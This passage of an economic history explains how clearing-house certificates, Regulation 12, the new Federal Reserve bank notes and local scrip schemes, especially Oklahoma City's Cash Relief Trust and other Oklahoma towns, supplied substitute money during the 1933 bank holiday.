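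If the mill's bank failed, the committee could sell the pledged loans. According to Thies's *Clearinghouse Certificates during the Great Depression* (2020), the other members usually guaranteed the certificates as well. But certificates were not legal tender, so nobody had to accept them. Thies argues that they stayed at or near par (buying as much as official money of the same face value) as long as banks issued few of them compared with what borrowers owed. A shopkeeper with a $500 loan to repay would take $500 of certificates at full value, because they cancelled $500 of debt.

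Certificates also largely avoided leakage. A worker who hid $20 in notes at home took $20 out of the banks' reserves, but hiding $20 in certificates took no cash from the banks and left him with paper that was hard to spend outside the city and that the banks meant to withdraw within months. *Millions Learn To Use Scrip As Banks Issue New Currency*, an Associated Press report of 6 March, said that banks would not cash certificates during the emergency, so the certificates would not deplete their funds.

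### What certificates did in 1907

In the panic of 1907, clearing houses issued $238 million of certificates, and banks, employers and others issued another $96 million of scrip. Employers' payroll cheques made up the largest part of this scrip. Thies takes both totals from the economist A. Piatt Andrew, who surveyed the panic's substitute money in 1908.

The public never used much of the $238 million in certificates. New York accounted for more than a third of the total, and Hoag's *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* treats it as the main example of a clearing house that did not issue certificates to the public. New York banks used large-denomination certificates to pay one another, which freed their notes for customers. In several other regions, clearing houses printed small-denomination certificates that workers could spend. The precedent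 for paying a mill's wages in certificates therefore came mostly from outside New York, although in 1933 New York did plan notes of $1 to $50 for the public.

New York's banks issued their first certificates of the panic on 26 October 1907 and cancelled the last on 28 March 1908. Sources differ on the total issued. One table in Thies gives $101.1 million, with at most $88.4 million outstanding at once. According to a news report in *New York Clearing House (New York, NY)*, the clearing house's president said in January 1908 that the total was $97 million, that banks had used only $74 million of it, and that they had already returned most of the certificates.

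The certificates seem to have worked. Thies cites Gorton and Tallman, who found that in New York's panics the premium on currency fell from about 5 percent to about 1 percent soon after the clearing house issued certificates. The price of $100 in notes, paid in certified cheques, thus fell from about $105 to about $101.

The certificates were of doubtful legality. Federal law put a prohibitive tax on private banknotes, but the government did not collect it during panics. In 1914, when the outbreak of war in Europe caused another squeeze, banks had a lawful alternative. National banks issued about $400 million of official emergency notes against commercial loans and local government bonds, and the clearing houses issued about $200 million of certificates for use between banks. The emergency notes carried a penalty rate of interest, so banks retired them quickly. Official emergency money backed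 by ordinary bank assets therefore had a precedent by 1933.

### The memorandum of 15 February

On 15 February 1933, the day after Michigan's governor closed the state's banks, an unnamed Federal Reserve official completed a memorandum titled *Proposed Plan for the Issuance of Secured or Unsecured Bank Scrip* (1933). The official doubted that the panic of 1907 was a useful guide. In earlier panics, banks had good assets but too little currency, so they limited cash withdrawals but not transfers between banks. The official argued that there had been no shortage of currency since the Reserve Banks opened. Some banks in 1933 could not let customers withdraw or transfer their deposits because they had run short of assets that anyone would lend against.

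Scrip looked almost pointless, because a bank with assets good enough to back it should have been able to borrow real money against them from another bank, a Reserve Bank or the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks.

But scrip had one advantage over a loan: it would "freeze" deposits in place. Suppose a bank with $400,000 of deposits borrows $100,000 to meet a run. Its depositors withdraw the $100,000 in cash or move it to other banks. The bank has lost a quarter of its deposits, owes its lender $100,000, and has pledged some of its best assets. If it instead pays the same depositors $100,000 in scrip, it keeps its cash and has no new lender to repay. It still owes $400,000, but now owes $100,000 of that to whoever holds the scrip.

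This worked only if the bank paid everyone in scrip, because any depositors paid in cash would gain at the expense of the rest. The writer therefore wanted every issuing bank to refuse all cash withdrawals and ordinary transfers. This was stricter than the rule Woodin adopted three weeks later, which let banks pay out cash for wages and necessities.

The memorandum set out four ways to issue scrip, without putting figures on the discounts (how far below face value the scrip would trade):

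| Who issues the scrip | What backs it | Expected value in the community | Expected value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the banks in a community | Sound collateral held by a trustee | Would probably pass as currency if banks and public cooperated fully | Accepted only at a discount |
| Some of the banks | Sound collateral held by a trustee | Would circulate less widely than if all the banks took part | A greater discount |
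| All the banks | A joint guarantee, no collateral | Accepted at a discount, because people had nothing else | Not accepted |
| Some of the banks | Only the issuing bank's promise | Would not circulate except at a heavy discount | No separate forecast |

The writer thought it risky for only some of a town's banks to issue scrip. Customers would withdraw real currency from the other banks, partly because it would be worth more than scrip and partly because the scrip would make the issuing banks look weak. These withdrawals could start a run on a bank that had been safe.

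Even the best plan left a problem with payments between towns. When a Reserve Bank collected a cheque, it added real money to a member bank's reserve account, which it could not do if the payer's bank would honour the cheque only in scrip. If the cheque was marked payable in scrip, or the payee had agreed to take scrip, the Reserve Bank could collect the scrip and send it on. Otherwise, the cheque would come back unpaid. So a grocer whose bank paid only in scrip could pay a wholesaler in another city only if the wholesaler would accept scrip from the grocer's town.

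### Regulation 12

Some Federal Reserve officials did not share the writer's doubts. *Index, January* (1933) summarises the Federal Reserve Board's minutes for these weeks, giving the positions people took but few of their reasons. On 28 February Board member Adolph Miller suggested using certificates in districts where states had restricted their banks. The next day Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills, Woodin's predecessor, brought the Board a memorandum from President Hoover on using them to release frozen deposits. Miller urged the Board to promote them as far as possible. Mills responded by describing the difficulties of using them across the country.

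After New York's banks closed on Saturday 4 March, the bankers went ahead with clearing-house certificates. According to Thies, the American Bank Note Company's crews worked around the clock on New York's order, and more orders came in from Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia. The Associated Press described a caller who wanted $20 million in fives and was told he could not have them before Wednesday or Thursday. It also reported a belief that bankers were working on a uniform national standard of collateral, so that one city's certificates could be accepted in another. Such a standard would have removed much of the weakness that the February memorandum had identified.

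The bankers still needed Washington's permission. Woodin gave it on Tuesday 7 March in Regulation 12, printed in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*. Clearing houses, and other associations formed to provide "an adequately secured medium of temporary exchange", could issue certificates against the sound assets of banks. He attached three conditions:

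- No association could issue certificates before Friday 10 March unless he gave it his consent.
- Each bank had to distribute its certificates to depositors and other creditors pro rata, meaning in proportion to what it owed each of them.
- He could revoke the permission if he proposed a national plan that the certificates might undermine.

The pro rata condition treated depositors equally, as the February memorandum had advised, but it made certificates an awkward way to pay wages. Suppose a bank with $400,000 of deposits has sound assets to back $40,000 of certificates, so it can give each depositor certificates worth 10 percent of their deposit. A mill with $10,000 on deposit gets $1,000 towards a $2,000 payroll, while a wealthy depositor with $50,000 and no workers to pay gets $5,000. In earlier panics, Thies writes, banks had typically lent scrip to employers or given it to depositors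 who came to withdraw money. Regulation 12 did not clearly allow banks to favour either group. Regulation 10, issued the same day, let the bank pay the mill's whole payroll in cash if it had enough notes.

### New York's certificates and Woodin's change of plan

New York's governor, Herbert Lehman, wanted a scrip scheme for his whole state. The legislature approved it on 7 March, and an Emergency Certificate Corporation was ready to issue scrip against banks' sound assets. Unlike a clearing house, the corporation could in principle serve depositors of sound banks anywhere in the state, including small towns.

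By the next day the bankers' enthusiasm was fading. The Reserve Banks had begun to supply member banks with notes for wages and necessities, and Woodin said real currency would circulate nationwide in place of scrip. The Press Association's *U.S.A. Clean-Up* reported that he was abandoning the formal plan for scrip, but that some towns would probably still issue it because many banks outside the Federal Reserve System had already prepared their own.

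On Thursday 9 March, the day Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, Woodin issued a more permissive statement. It said he "interposes no objection" to certificates where local conditions made them necessary, and Regulation 12 remained in effect. Yet Gatch, citing Susan Kennedy's history of the banking crisis, writes that Woodin forbade New York State to issue its certificates. The two positions are compatible if Woodin would tolerate local paper in towns short of cash but not a rival currency for the country's financial centre. Neither the regulation nor the statement makes that distinction explicit.

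Other cities had been waiting to see what New York did, and most now dropped their plans or cut them back. Cincinnati's clearing house had already printed and distributed certificates, but its bankers did not know whether they could use them, according to the newspaper report *Banks Closed Today; Ready To Issue Scrip*. Chicago got as far as printing certificates, and the American Numismatic Association's *Chicago notes highlight depression-era numismatics* describes a cancelled $20 example dated 8 March.

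Woodin left Regulation 12 in force when the banks reopened, but on 16 March he limited it with Interpretation 11. Under the interpretation, a bank licensed for normal business could not make depositors accept certificates for any part of a withdrawal, though an unlicensed bank could still use them. Without this limit, a licensed bank could have advertised itself as open while paying its customers in local certificates, and its licence would have given them little assurance. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 1189* (1933), dated 19 March, gave bankers the interpretation and the full text of Regulation 12.

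### How the new currency worked

The Emergency Banking Act let the Reserve Banks issue more Federal Reserve *bank* notes as the new official currency. The name is easily confused with Federal Reserve notes, which made up most of the Reserve Banks' ordinary paper money. Federal Reserve notes needed 40 percent gold backing, but the act set no gold requirement for the bank notes.

A Reserve Bank obtained Federal Reserve Bank notes by depositing assets with the Treasurer of the United States. It received notes equal to the full face value of government bonds and up to 90 percent of the estimated value of other assets, such as business loans acquired from member banks. The notes were a debt of the issuing Reserve Bank, and either that bank or the Treasury would exchange them for other lawful money on demand.

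The act had also widened the collateral on which member banks could borrow, so a bank could now turn its ordinary loans into currency. Suppose the mill's bank pledges its $100,000 of business loans to the Reserve Bank and borrows $80,000 on a promissory note. The Reserve Bank deposits that note with the Treasurer and can receive up to $72,000 of new currency.

The new currency worked much like clearing-house certificates, with the Reserve Bank in place of the clearing-house committee. In both cases a bank pledged assets it could not quickly sell, got paper money for part of their value, and had a reason to reverse the deal after the panic. With the new currency, that reason was the penalty rate the bank paid on its loan and the tax the Reserve Bank paid on the notes. The act also ended most new issues once the president declared the emergency over.

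The new notes differed from clearing-house certificates mainly in where people could spend them. The act made the notes receivable at par throughout the United States, for the same purposes as national bank notes. A grocer could therefore use them to pay his wholesaler, which he could rarely do with certificates. But being accepted everywhere also made the notes worth hoarding, so officials could safely issue them only if people stopped wanting to hoard or if banks kept refusing withdrawals for hoarding, as Woodin required on 12 March.

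In his radio address of 12 March, Roosevelt said that the notes were "not fiat currency". Fiat currency is backed only by the government's word, but he said the Reserve Banks would issue these notes only against good assets. Financial History describes the permitted quantity as virtually unlimited, though in practice the limit was the supply of assets that the Reserve Banks would accept.

### Did the government block a remedy that worked?

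In the economist Thies's account, clearing houses had rescued the country from earlier panics out of self-interest and without central direction. In March 1933 they were ready to issue hundreds of millions of dollars in certificates, and merchants and the public wanted them. Woodin called representatives of the New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Richmond clearing houses to Washington, seemed at first to approve their plans, and then refused permission. Thies thinks that a temporary private remedy would have let the economy return to its old ways, but that the new administration wanted lasting power over money.

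Regulation 12 allowed any clearing house that met Woodin's conditions to issue certificates from 10 March without applying to him, so its text does not support the claim that he refused permission across the board. He repeated this permission on 9 March and was still interpreting the regulation a week later. Gatch counted fifteen clearing houses that issued certificates, including the one in Ponca City, and about twice as many that prepared them but never released them. Bankers in 1933 were better placed than those in 1907 in that they had written federal permission, although Regulation 12 did not mention the tax on private banknotes.

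But fifteen is very few when about 250 cities had an active clearing house, and Woodin's conditions help explain why. He kept the certificates out of use for most of the holiday's first week, when they would have been most useful, and warned that he might cancel them. A clearing house that went ahead had to value collateral, pay printers and persuade shopkeepers to accept paper that Washington might soon replace. Thies's word "intervention" is fair for New York, where Woodin does seem to have refused outright, but elsewhere he mostly discouraged certificates by promising something better.

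Thies also points to collectors' catalogues, in which banks and clearing houses account for 79 percent of the scrip listed for 1907 but only 28 percent for 1933. The share fell mainly because the 1933 catalogue is much bigger and lists far more scrip from towns, shops and other issuers. The percentages work out at about 970 bank and clearing-house items for 1907 and about 870 for 1933. The catalogues count varieties of paper rather than dollars, and the one for 1933 includes some paper that never circulated.

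According to Gatch, Federal Reserve officials in Washington objected to a national scrip plan because they believed the System could already expand the currency as much as necessary, and they feared that widespread scrip would encourage demands for reckless monetary experiments.

The first objection is hard to reconcile with the Emergency Banking Act. If the existing arrangements had been adequate, Congress would not have needed to create a new kind of note or widen the Reserve Banks' lending. The officials' claim that they were adequate became true only after the act passed.

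The second fear was at least reasonable. Many people in 1933 wanted the government to print money to raise prices, and that May Senator Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma got Congress to give the president considerable powers to do so. He succeeded without a national scrip plan, though, so it is unclear how much difference one would have made. Certificates were also an odd thing to worry about, because banks had to back them with assets and withdrew them after every panic, while a government that printed money to raise prices would want it to stay in circulation.

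### Currency or acceptable assets

Which side had the better case depends partly on what the banks were short of. According to the February memorandum, they were short of good assets, which was surely true of many weak banks. Neither certificates nor the new currency would have saved those banks, because Regulation 12 allowed only certificates backed by sound assets, and a Reserve Bank would not lend on bad loans.

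The strongest banks had the assets to cover their deposits, but they relied on a Reserve Bank whose gold was running out. *First National Bank (New York, NY)* quotes a committee of the New York Clearing House as saying in early March that its members could pay "every dollar of their deposits" through the Reserve Bank. The Cato Institute also describes these banks as in remarkably good condition.

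By then the memorandum's statement that there was no shortage of currency was out of date. The Board's minutes for 3 March record heavy demands for currency and rapidly falling reserve ratios. Certificates would have eased the strain on gold because they needed no gold reserve. The new Federal Reserve bank notes needed none either, and people could spend them anywhere. After 9 March, a sound member bank had little reason to prefer certificates, except during the few days it took to print and ship the new notes. The new currency was also only mildly tested, since depositors brought cash back when the banks reopened instead of demanding more.

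A banker in Alfalfa County, Oklahoma, argued against scrip in a letter to Senator Thomas on 7 March, which Gatch quotes. If scrip needed good credit behind it, he asked, why could banks not take that credit to the Reserve Banks and get real currency? Two days later Congress largely gave member banks what he wanted, but it did not let Reserve Banks lend directly to state banks outside the System until 24 March. Even then, a state bank needed its state supervisor's approval and a declaration that it was sound, and the Reserve Bank had to examine it thoroughly before lending. For most of March these banks could get the new currency only through another bank. A town with only nonmember state banks therefore had the strongest case for scrip, but was unlikely to have a clearing house to issue it.

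## Substitute money in Oklahoma, town by town

Only one of Oklahoma's 252 state banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System, and many of the others kept their reserves at national banks in larger cities. Gatch found seven Oklahoma cities where businesses or banks put emergency money into circulation around the time of the bank holiday. His history covers them almost day by day, relying largely on local newspapers. Readers should treat those reports with some caution because several publishers were issuing scrip themselves. A Bristow publisher ran that town's scrip scheme, and the company that owned the *Daily Oklahoman* was the second customer of the Oklahoma City scheme.

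### The payday that Oklahoma City missed

Oklahoma's banks closed before the national holiday began. On the evening of Wednesday 1 March 1933, Governor William H. Murray shut them for three days so that the legislature could pass a law on restricted withdrawals. The order covered the Saturday payday and ran until Monday morning. On Friday he extended it to the following Wednesday. The state bank commissioner, William J. Barnett, ruled that banks could not use their frozen assets to back clearing-house certificates, as they had in earlier panics.

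Bankers also had reason to fear paying wages in cash. Oklahoma City's clearing house had advanced the legislature $12,000 for salaries, and large depositors threatened to go to court if the banks released any more money for payrolls. When the First National Bank in Enid stayed open despite Murray's order, he declared martial law within twenty feet of the building and sent the National Guard to close it. The bank's president was an oil man who had often clashed with Murray over limits on oil production, according to a newspaper report in *First National Bank (Enid, OK)*.

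The banks therefore left the problem to employers. Hubert Hudson of the Oklahoma Railway Company, which ran the city's streetcars, needed about $17,000 for Saturday's wages. On Friday afternoon he and other businessmen founded the Cash Reserve Association, and a law firm worked through the night on its plan. A company would write the association a cheque for $101 on its frozen bank account and receive $100 of scrip, with the extra dollar covering running costs. Only reputable firms could buy scrip. The banks would not guarantee it, but they would tell the association about a buyer's finances and informally set aside an equal amount of the buyer's balance.

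The organisers planned to print $600,000 as 200,000 ones, 40,000 fives and 20,000 tens. They chose paper that banks used for cheques, which was hard for forgers to get, and had the printer add the words "This is Not United States Currency".

Lawyers' doubts delayed the scrip on Saturday, and many payrolls went unpaid. Gatch notes that one delicate point was an old Oklahoma law against paying miners in company scrip. The city government paid its relief workers $5,486 from cash on hand. Most downtown merchants stopped taking cheques that day, although they still gave credit to customers they knew. The streetcar company reported that rides had fallen by 10 percent since the banks closed, and it later gave each of its unpaid workers $5 from the fare boxes.

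### How the Cash Relief Trust worked

On Sunday 5 March, 500 businessmen met at the chamber of commerce to hear about a revised scheme, the Cash Relief Trust, and raised $10,000 to run it. The association had meant to seek a state charter, but the trust did not need one because it was based on a private agreement that its organisers filed at the county courthouse.

The businessmen who formed the trust promised collectively to redeem the scrip. Each buyer also made an agreement with its own bank. Gatch also calls this agreement a guarantee of redemption but does not say who would pay if the bank could not. Gatch writes elsewhere, in *Local Money in the United States during the Great Depression*, that legal concerns kept this type of scrip from being a liability of particular banks. The promise was therefore probably the buyer's.

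Three trustees decided which firms could buy substitute money. One of them, Herbert Peck, was a former vice president of the First National Bank and the lawyer for the *Daily Oklahoman*'s publisher. Because the trustees could not test a cheque by presenting it for payment, they had to travel from bank to bank to inspect each applicant's account.

Suppose the mill from the earlier examples is in Oklahoma City, with $10,000 in a frozen account and $2,000 of wages to pay:

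1. The mill applies for $2,000 of scrip and gives the trustees permission to look at its account. A trustee visits the bank, sees the $10,000 and approves the sale.
2. The mill writes the trust a cheque for $2,000. The bank cannot pay it yet, but it sets aside $2,000 of the mill's balance so that the mill cannot spend the same money twice.
3. The mill pays its workers in scrip. One of them buys $3 of groceries with a $5 note and gets two $1 notes of scrip in change.
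4. The grocer pays his clerk and his electricity bill in scrip. His wholesaler in another city will not take it, so he keeps the rest.
5. When the banks reopen, the trust collects the mill's cheque. The grocer hands in his scrip and receives ordinary currency.

The mill ends up with $8,000 in the bank, as if it had drawn its payroll in cash. But as with clearing-house certificates, no cash leaves the bank during the holiday, even if a worker hides the scrip at home. As far as Gatch reports, the trustees checked only whether a firm had the money. Unlike bankers applying the Treasury's exemption for wages, they did not have to judge whether the firm's spending was essential.

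If the mill's bank had never reopened, the mill's cheque would have been worth only what depositors eventually recovered. The businessmen behind the trust would then have had to redeem the scrip from their own funds. The workers and the grocer would have lost money only if those businessmen could not pay.

The trust sold scrip only in lots of $1,000. Few small shops had a payroll that large, so the city's retail merchants' association asked for lots of $500, but the organisers refused.

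### Murray's objections and the Treasury's announcement

Governor Murray attacked the plan on Monday 6 March. He reminded the public that before Oklahoma became a state, coal operators there had paid miners in scrip that was good only at the company's own store, where prices were "outrageously high". He and other founders of the state had set out to end the practice. Now a group of firms proposed to issue scrip "without limit", backed only by their own guarantee, which would be worthless if they went bankrupt. Murray particularly warned small businessmen not to accept it. His newspaper, the *Blue Valley Farmer*, later explained that he would accept scrip from clearing houses because bank assets backed it.

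Murray was wrong about the limit, because the trust had printed a fixed amount and checked each buyer's balance. His comparison with the coal companies was also weak, since a miner could spend company scrip at only one store, while more than 140 Oklahoma City firms agreed to take the trust's notes. But he had found a weakness in the guarantee. The guarantors kept their own money in the same closed banks, and on 6 March nobody knew which of those banks would reopen. If a large one had failed, the buyers' cheques could have become worthless just as the guarantors' cash was tied up. He was also right to worry about small shopkeepers, who would be taking scrip from customers while the trust's minimum purchase kept most of them from buying it to pay wages.

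The state had little to offer in place of money. Barnett had already ruled out clearing-house certificates backed by frozen assets. He remembered that in 1907 people had used cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on itself, and he told Oklahomans to get used to cheques instead of money. Most downtown merchants in Oklahoma City stopped accepting cheques the next day. Soon afterwards Barnett told bankers not to issue even cashier's cheques until instructions came from Washington.

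That same Monday, the trust learned that Treasury Secretary Woodin would ease the banking restrictions so employers could meet their payrolls. It postponed its opening and left the $600,000 in the vaults of the First National Bank. Seminole, Cushing, Sapulpa and Guthrie also paused their schemes, some because of Murray's attack and others to see what larger cities or Washington would do.

Woodin issued the wage exemption on Tuesday, but the trust opened anyway on Wednesday 8 March. Gatch does not explain why employers still needed scrip. The reason may be that the exemption allowed banks to pay wages but did not require them to, and it left state banks subject to Murray's closure. On Tuesday Barnett let Oklahoma's banks open only to make change. Firms that had missed Saturday's payroll had therefore waited two more days, partly because of an announcement that did not get them any cash.

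### Who accepted the scrip

The trust issued $34,500 in scrip on its first day. The streetcar company took $9,000 and the *Daily Oklahoman*'s publisher took $12,000. To encourage people to use the scrip, the streetcar company accepted a dollar of it for a 50-cent ride card and gave 50 cents in silver as change.

By Thursday, $88,400 in scrip was in circulation. The city government was the largest buyer. It had paid its employees in warrants (orders on the city treasury) that no bank would cash, so it bought scrip to cash them, and it accepted several hundred dollars of the scrip back for bills and fees. On Friday the trust finally cut its minimum sale to $500 and approved 24 applications, its most in a day. The amount in circulation peaked that weekend at $132,000, or 22 percent of what the trust had printed.

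Firms with debts outside the city were the most reluctant to take scrip. Wholesalers declined it if they had to pay distant suppliers. The telephone company, Southwestern Bell, also declined it, citing its own obligations elsewhere. Locally owned petrol stations were willing to take it, but chain stations hesitated. County offices refused scrip for taxes and court costs, even though the city accepted it for fines and licences.

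Other businesses accepted the substitute money with conditions. Building and loan associations treated it like a cheque and credited a customer's payment only after collecting the money. Many shops gave change only if the customer spent at least half the value of the note. Without that rule, someone could have bought a five-cent item with a $5 note and taken most of the shop's cash as change.

Murray said on 9 March that the scrip was worth "a hundred cents on the dollar" where it was issued but worthless for anything else. He meant this as an insult, but it is good evidence that the scrip was at par within the city. It is better evidence than the *Daily Oklahoman*'s praise because Murray had no interest in making the scheme look successful.

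### Redemption

Oklahoma City's major banks reopened on Monday 13 March, and customers deposited five times as much as they withdrew. The trust redeemed about $50,000 of scrip before it closed at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. It gave holders until 3 June to bring in the rest, after which the notes would be worthless. By Friday 17 March only about $15,000 was still outstanding.

That Friday the trustees watched $564,543 of redeemed and unissued scrip burn in the furnaces of the First National Bank building. If the printer delivered the full $600,000, then $35,457 was not burned, more than twice the amount reported as outstanding. Some redeemed notes may not have been burned, or one of the totals may be wrong.

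People never returned a few notes, worth $729 by one account and $921 by another. Some had lost them and others kept them as souvenirs. Under the trust's terms, the money behind these notes went to the Community Trust, which received $21.22 after expenses.

### Pay cheques, pledged securities and one-dollar warrants

In Oklahoma City, employers had to buy scrip before payday. Several smaller towns let them write ordinary pay cheques, which someone else exchanged for scrip. This suited oil towns because companies only had to send their cheques as usual.

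Bristow's chamber of commerce set up a "scrip bank" on Friday 3 March and approved $2,000 of certificates for the next day. Two closed banks lent it their staff. The scrip bank took in payroll cheques and gave out certificates as small as 25 cents, which helped shops that were short of coins. The scheme finished with a surplus of $2.37.

In Seminole, workers got scrip through local merchants. A worker with a $20 cheque from an oil company took it to a shopkeeper, who passed it to the town's association as collateral and received scrip in exchange. The shopkeeper and the association's officers signed the scrip, so each note carried the name of someone local people knew and who had reason to be careful about whose cheques he took. Fifty merchants and businessmen had pledged to back the redemption.

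Ponca City began with a plan much like Oklahoma City's. Its retailers' association planned to issue $50,000 of scrip to firms that signed over an equal claim on their bank accounts. Barnett's warnings stopped this. The organisers then regrouped as the Kay County Clearing House Association, made up of six banks in Ponca City and two neighbouring towns. A town without a clearing house could evidently create one in a few days if its bankers cooperated.

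The new association backed its certificates with securities instead of frozen deposits. One committee approved the securities and another held them. Each bank issued certificates in its own name for up to 90 percent of the value of its pledged securities. The association thought the area might need $100,000 in certificates, but its banks issued only $25,000.

Guthrie's merchants also considered scrip, but on 7 March the city council voted to pay February's salaries in one-dollar warrants. A warrant for a full month's salary was almost useless in a shop because nobody could give change for it. The clerk's office stayed open all night preparing the small warrants, and on 8 March the city paid out more than $4,000 to 43 workers, an average of over 90 warrants each. Once these were circulating, the merchants dropped their plan. Miami, Oklahoma, paid $3,000 of salaries in five-dollar warrants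 backed by bonds.

Local people also owed some private firms enough money that the firms could issue their own scrip. The *Ponca City News* issued $1,400, and the Bartlesville newspaper paid its employees $500 in scrip. Shopkeepers accepted it because they could use it to pay for advertising. The Seminole Creamery Company paid farmers in "Milk and Cream Certificates", which the farmers spent in shops and the shops used to buy the creamery's products. In Oklahoma City, grocers sold coupon books that employers could give to workers and deduct from their wages.

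Gatch's figures for the main issues are as follows:

| City | What stood behind the paper | Printed or planned | Issued | Redemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City | Firms' frozen bank balances and a joint guarantee | $600,000 | $132,000 at the peak | About $15,000 left on 17 March, and under $1,000 in the end |
| Ponca City | Securities pledged by banks | Up to $100,000 | $25,000 | More than half on 16 March; $40 left by 1935 |
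| Bristow | Payroll cheques | $2,000 at first | $9,678.50 | $6,453.25 by 17 March |
| Sapulpa | Payroll cheques | $10,000 | Just under $2,400 | All but $146.50 within two days |
| Seminole | Payroll cheques and merchants' pledges | Not given | $2,500 in the first two hours | Quick, but no figure |
| Cushing | Payroll cheques | $10,000 | Not given | Quick, but no figure |
| Pauls Valley | Businesses' cheques | Not given | At least $1,071.60 | $1,071.60 |
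| Guthrie | The city's promise to pay | February salaries | More than $4,000 | Ahead of the city's other debts |

Of the towns with figures for both amounts, most issued much less substitute money than they had prepared, partly because the banks reopened within days of the first issues. Cushing also needed less than it expected because federal payments to military personnel and Indian tribes arrived on time.

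### When a bank stayed closed

The Oklahoma schemes ran for about ten days. They showed that a few businessmen could organise scrip over a weekend, that shops would take it at face value, and that the issuers could redeem nearly all of it. The guarantees went untested in most towns because most of the banks concerned reopened. One Oklahoma City bank, the Capitol State Bank, failed because of the crisis, but Gatch does not report whether any of the trust's customers banked there.

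Ponca City came closest to a real test of substitute money, because its First National Bank had issued $5,000 of certificates and could not reopen normally. The *Ponca City News* of 23 April, reprinted in *18170. First National Bank (Ponca City, OK)*, reported that about $78,000 of the bank's money was at the Fidelity National Bank in Kansas City, which was also open only with restrictions. An assistant cashier had also admitted to a $26,000 shortage in his department. Depositors could at first use only 5 percent of their old balances, and they got access to another 60 percent around the end of the year. *First National Bank (Ponca City, OK)* gives a recovery rate of 93.7 percent for depositors in a receivership that lasted until 1938.

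If the retailers had gone ahead with their original plan and the mill had bought $2,000 of scrip against a $10,000 account at this bank, the mill could have drawn only $500 in April. Somebody else would have had to find the other $1,500, or the holders would have had to wait. The certificates avoided this problem because a committee held securities to back them, separate from the bank's frozen deposits. By 1935 holders had redeemed all but $40 of the $25,000, while the receivership of the First National would last another three years. This supports Murray's view that scrip should be backed by bank assets rather than the promises of firms short of cash.

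It is harder to tell how much hardship the scrip prevented. Bankers in Muskogee told their clearing house to issue no scrip, and the city's three national banks reopened on schedule without incident. Norman decided it did not need scrip, because the state university and hospital paid their large staffs in state warrants. Gatch does not compare unpaid wages or lost sales in towns with and without scrip. In Oklahoma City, the missed payrolls and the 10 percent fall in streetcar rides show that the shortage was real, but the trust opened only five days before the banks reopened.

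A longer closure would have made it harder for shops to pay suppliers in other cities. A grocer could delay paying his wholesaler for a week or so, but after a month he would have needed new stock. By then he would have collected a lot of local scrip, but the wholesaler refused it, so issuing more would not have helped.

Businessmen in Carrington, North Dakota, planned for a longer closure. They sold $2,122.50 of scrip to merchants for cheques on frozen accounts, in a scheme much like Oklahoma City's. *Bank Holiday Scrip of Carrington, North Dakota* (Daniel, 1966) reports that their association planned to redeem the scrip gradually, as cash became available, if the banks reopened with limits on withdrawals. If it could not finish by 1 June, it would replace the old notes with a second issue. Neither measure was needed. The association began redeeming scrip on 16 March, four days before the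 local bank opened without restrictions, and holders turned in $748.50 on the first day.

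## Pay and local currency issued by employers and cities in other states

Local newspapers followed the scrip in Oklahoma and Carrington closely. For most other places, the evidence comes from later surveys and collectors' catalogues, which cover hundreds of issues but give most of them only a line or two. These entries usually include the issuer's name and sometimes whether shops accepted the scrip at face value, but rarely how many workers received it.

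Some issuers of scrip had money in a closed bank and needed something to pay with until the bank reopened. Others, mainly cities, were short of money because the Depression had left people unable to pay their taxes, so much of this scrip had little to do with the bank holiday. In Owosso, Michigan, local merchants, the city government and the school district each issued scrip during 1933.

Gatch classifies Depression scrip by what gave people the confidence to accept it. The types that mattered most for wages were scrip from an issuer people trusted, scrip backed by bank assets, and tax anticipation scrip, which a local government uses to pay its bills and accepts back for taxes. His classification also includes stamp scrip and scrip issued by barter groups.

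### Employers' own paper

In the mill town of New Bedford, Massachusetts, 24 companies met their March 1933 payrolls with cheques for one, two and five dollars. A worker owed $18 could receive three fives, a two and a one instead of an $18 cheque that few shops could change. The companies drew the cheques on accounts in three banks and gave them a standard appearance, so shopkeepers did not have to learn 24 designs. The cheques circulated at par, although national chain stores refused them. Gatch does not give the total issued or mention anyone inspecting the companies' balances, as the trustees did in Oklahoma City. Shopkeepers seem to have relied on what they knew of the mills.

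*Everything's on the Cuff Now in City*, a New York newspaper report from the first weekend of the closure, describes how a much smaller employer paid wages without a bank or a printer. Ira Sloman, who made rubber cement in Queens, paid his six employees with signed letters. In each letter he promised to honour it like money, accept it in trade, or let the holder present it at his bank when the bank reopened. His bookkeeper spent her $18 letter at a restaurant in the same building, which Sloman owned, and the restaurant's owner gave it back to him as part of the March rent. In effect, Sloman paid $18 of wages by collecting $18 less rent in cash. He could pay wages this way only as long as people nearby owed him money.

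The same report says that the Brooklyn Ash Removal Company gave its 1,200 employees typewritten orders for merchandise, worth $5 to $20 each. If each employee received one, the orders totaled between $6,000 and $24,000. Workers probably couldn't have used them to pay rent.

Shops and hotels also issued scrip. Many gave it to regular customers in exchange for cheques that nobody could cash, which helped because the business was better known than the customer. *Chattanooga Depression Scrip*, a collector's website, shows a $1 food order from the H. G. Hills grocery company that was valid in Tennessee, Kentucky, Alabama or Georgia. Chain stores were among the least willing to accept local scrip, but a chain with shops in four states could issue scrip that people could use much further from home.

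### Paper backed by bank accounts

In Springfield, Illinois, a Credit Clearing Committee issued many thousands of standard notes to 75 manufacturers and merchants. Each firm pledged bank deposits as collateral and received notes in proportion to its pledge. The scheme resembled Oklahoma City's trust, except that employees of the local banks staffed the committee. Gatch calls it "simple but elegant".

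Smaller cities and towns seem to have relied on bank scrip more than big cities did. Atlanta's banks waited for the Federal Reserve to supply new currency, while clearing houses in smaller Georgia cities issued their own notes to meet local payrolls. Arizona's legislature authorised clearing-house certificates, but the banks in Phoenix and Tucson kept theirs in the vault. Private issuers and banks in outlying towns supplied scrip instead. This pattern fits Washington's distribution of cash through the Reserve Banks, one of which was in Atlanta. The American Numismatic Association, a collectors' body, also describes scrip as especially common in small towns and rural areas, where banks stayed closed longer.

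Individual banks in Tennessee, Ohio, Illinois and Missouri issued notes to give depositors at least some of their money. Wisconsin authorised a uniform statewide scrip, based on a fraction of the deposits in closed banks. The state would accept it for taxes, so holders could use it even if a bank stayed shut.

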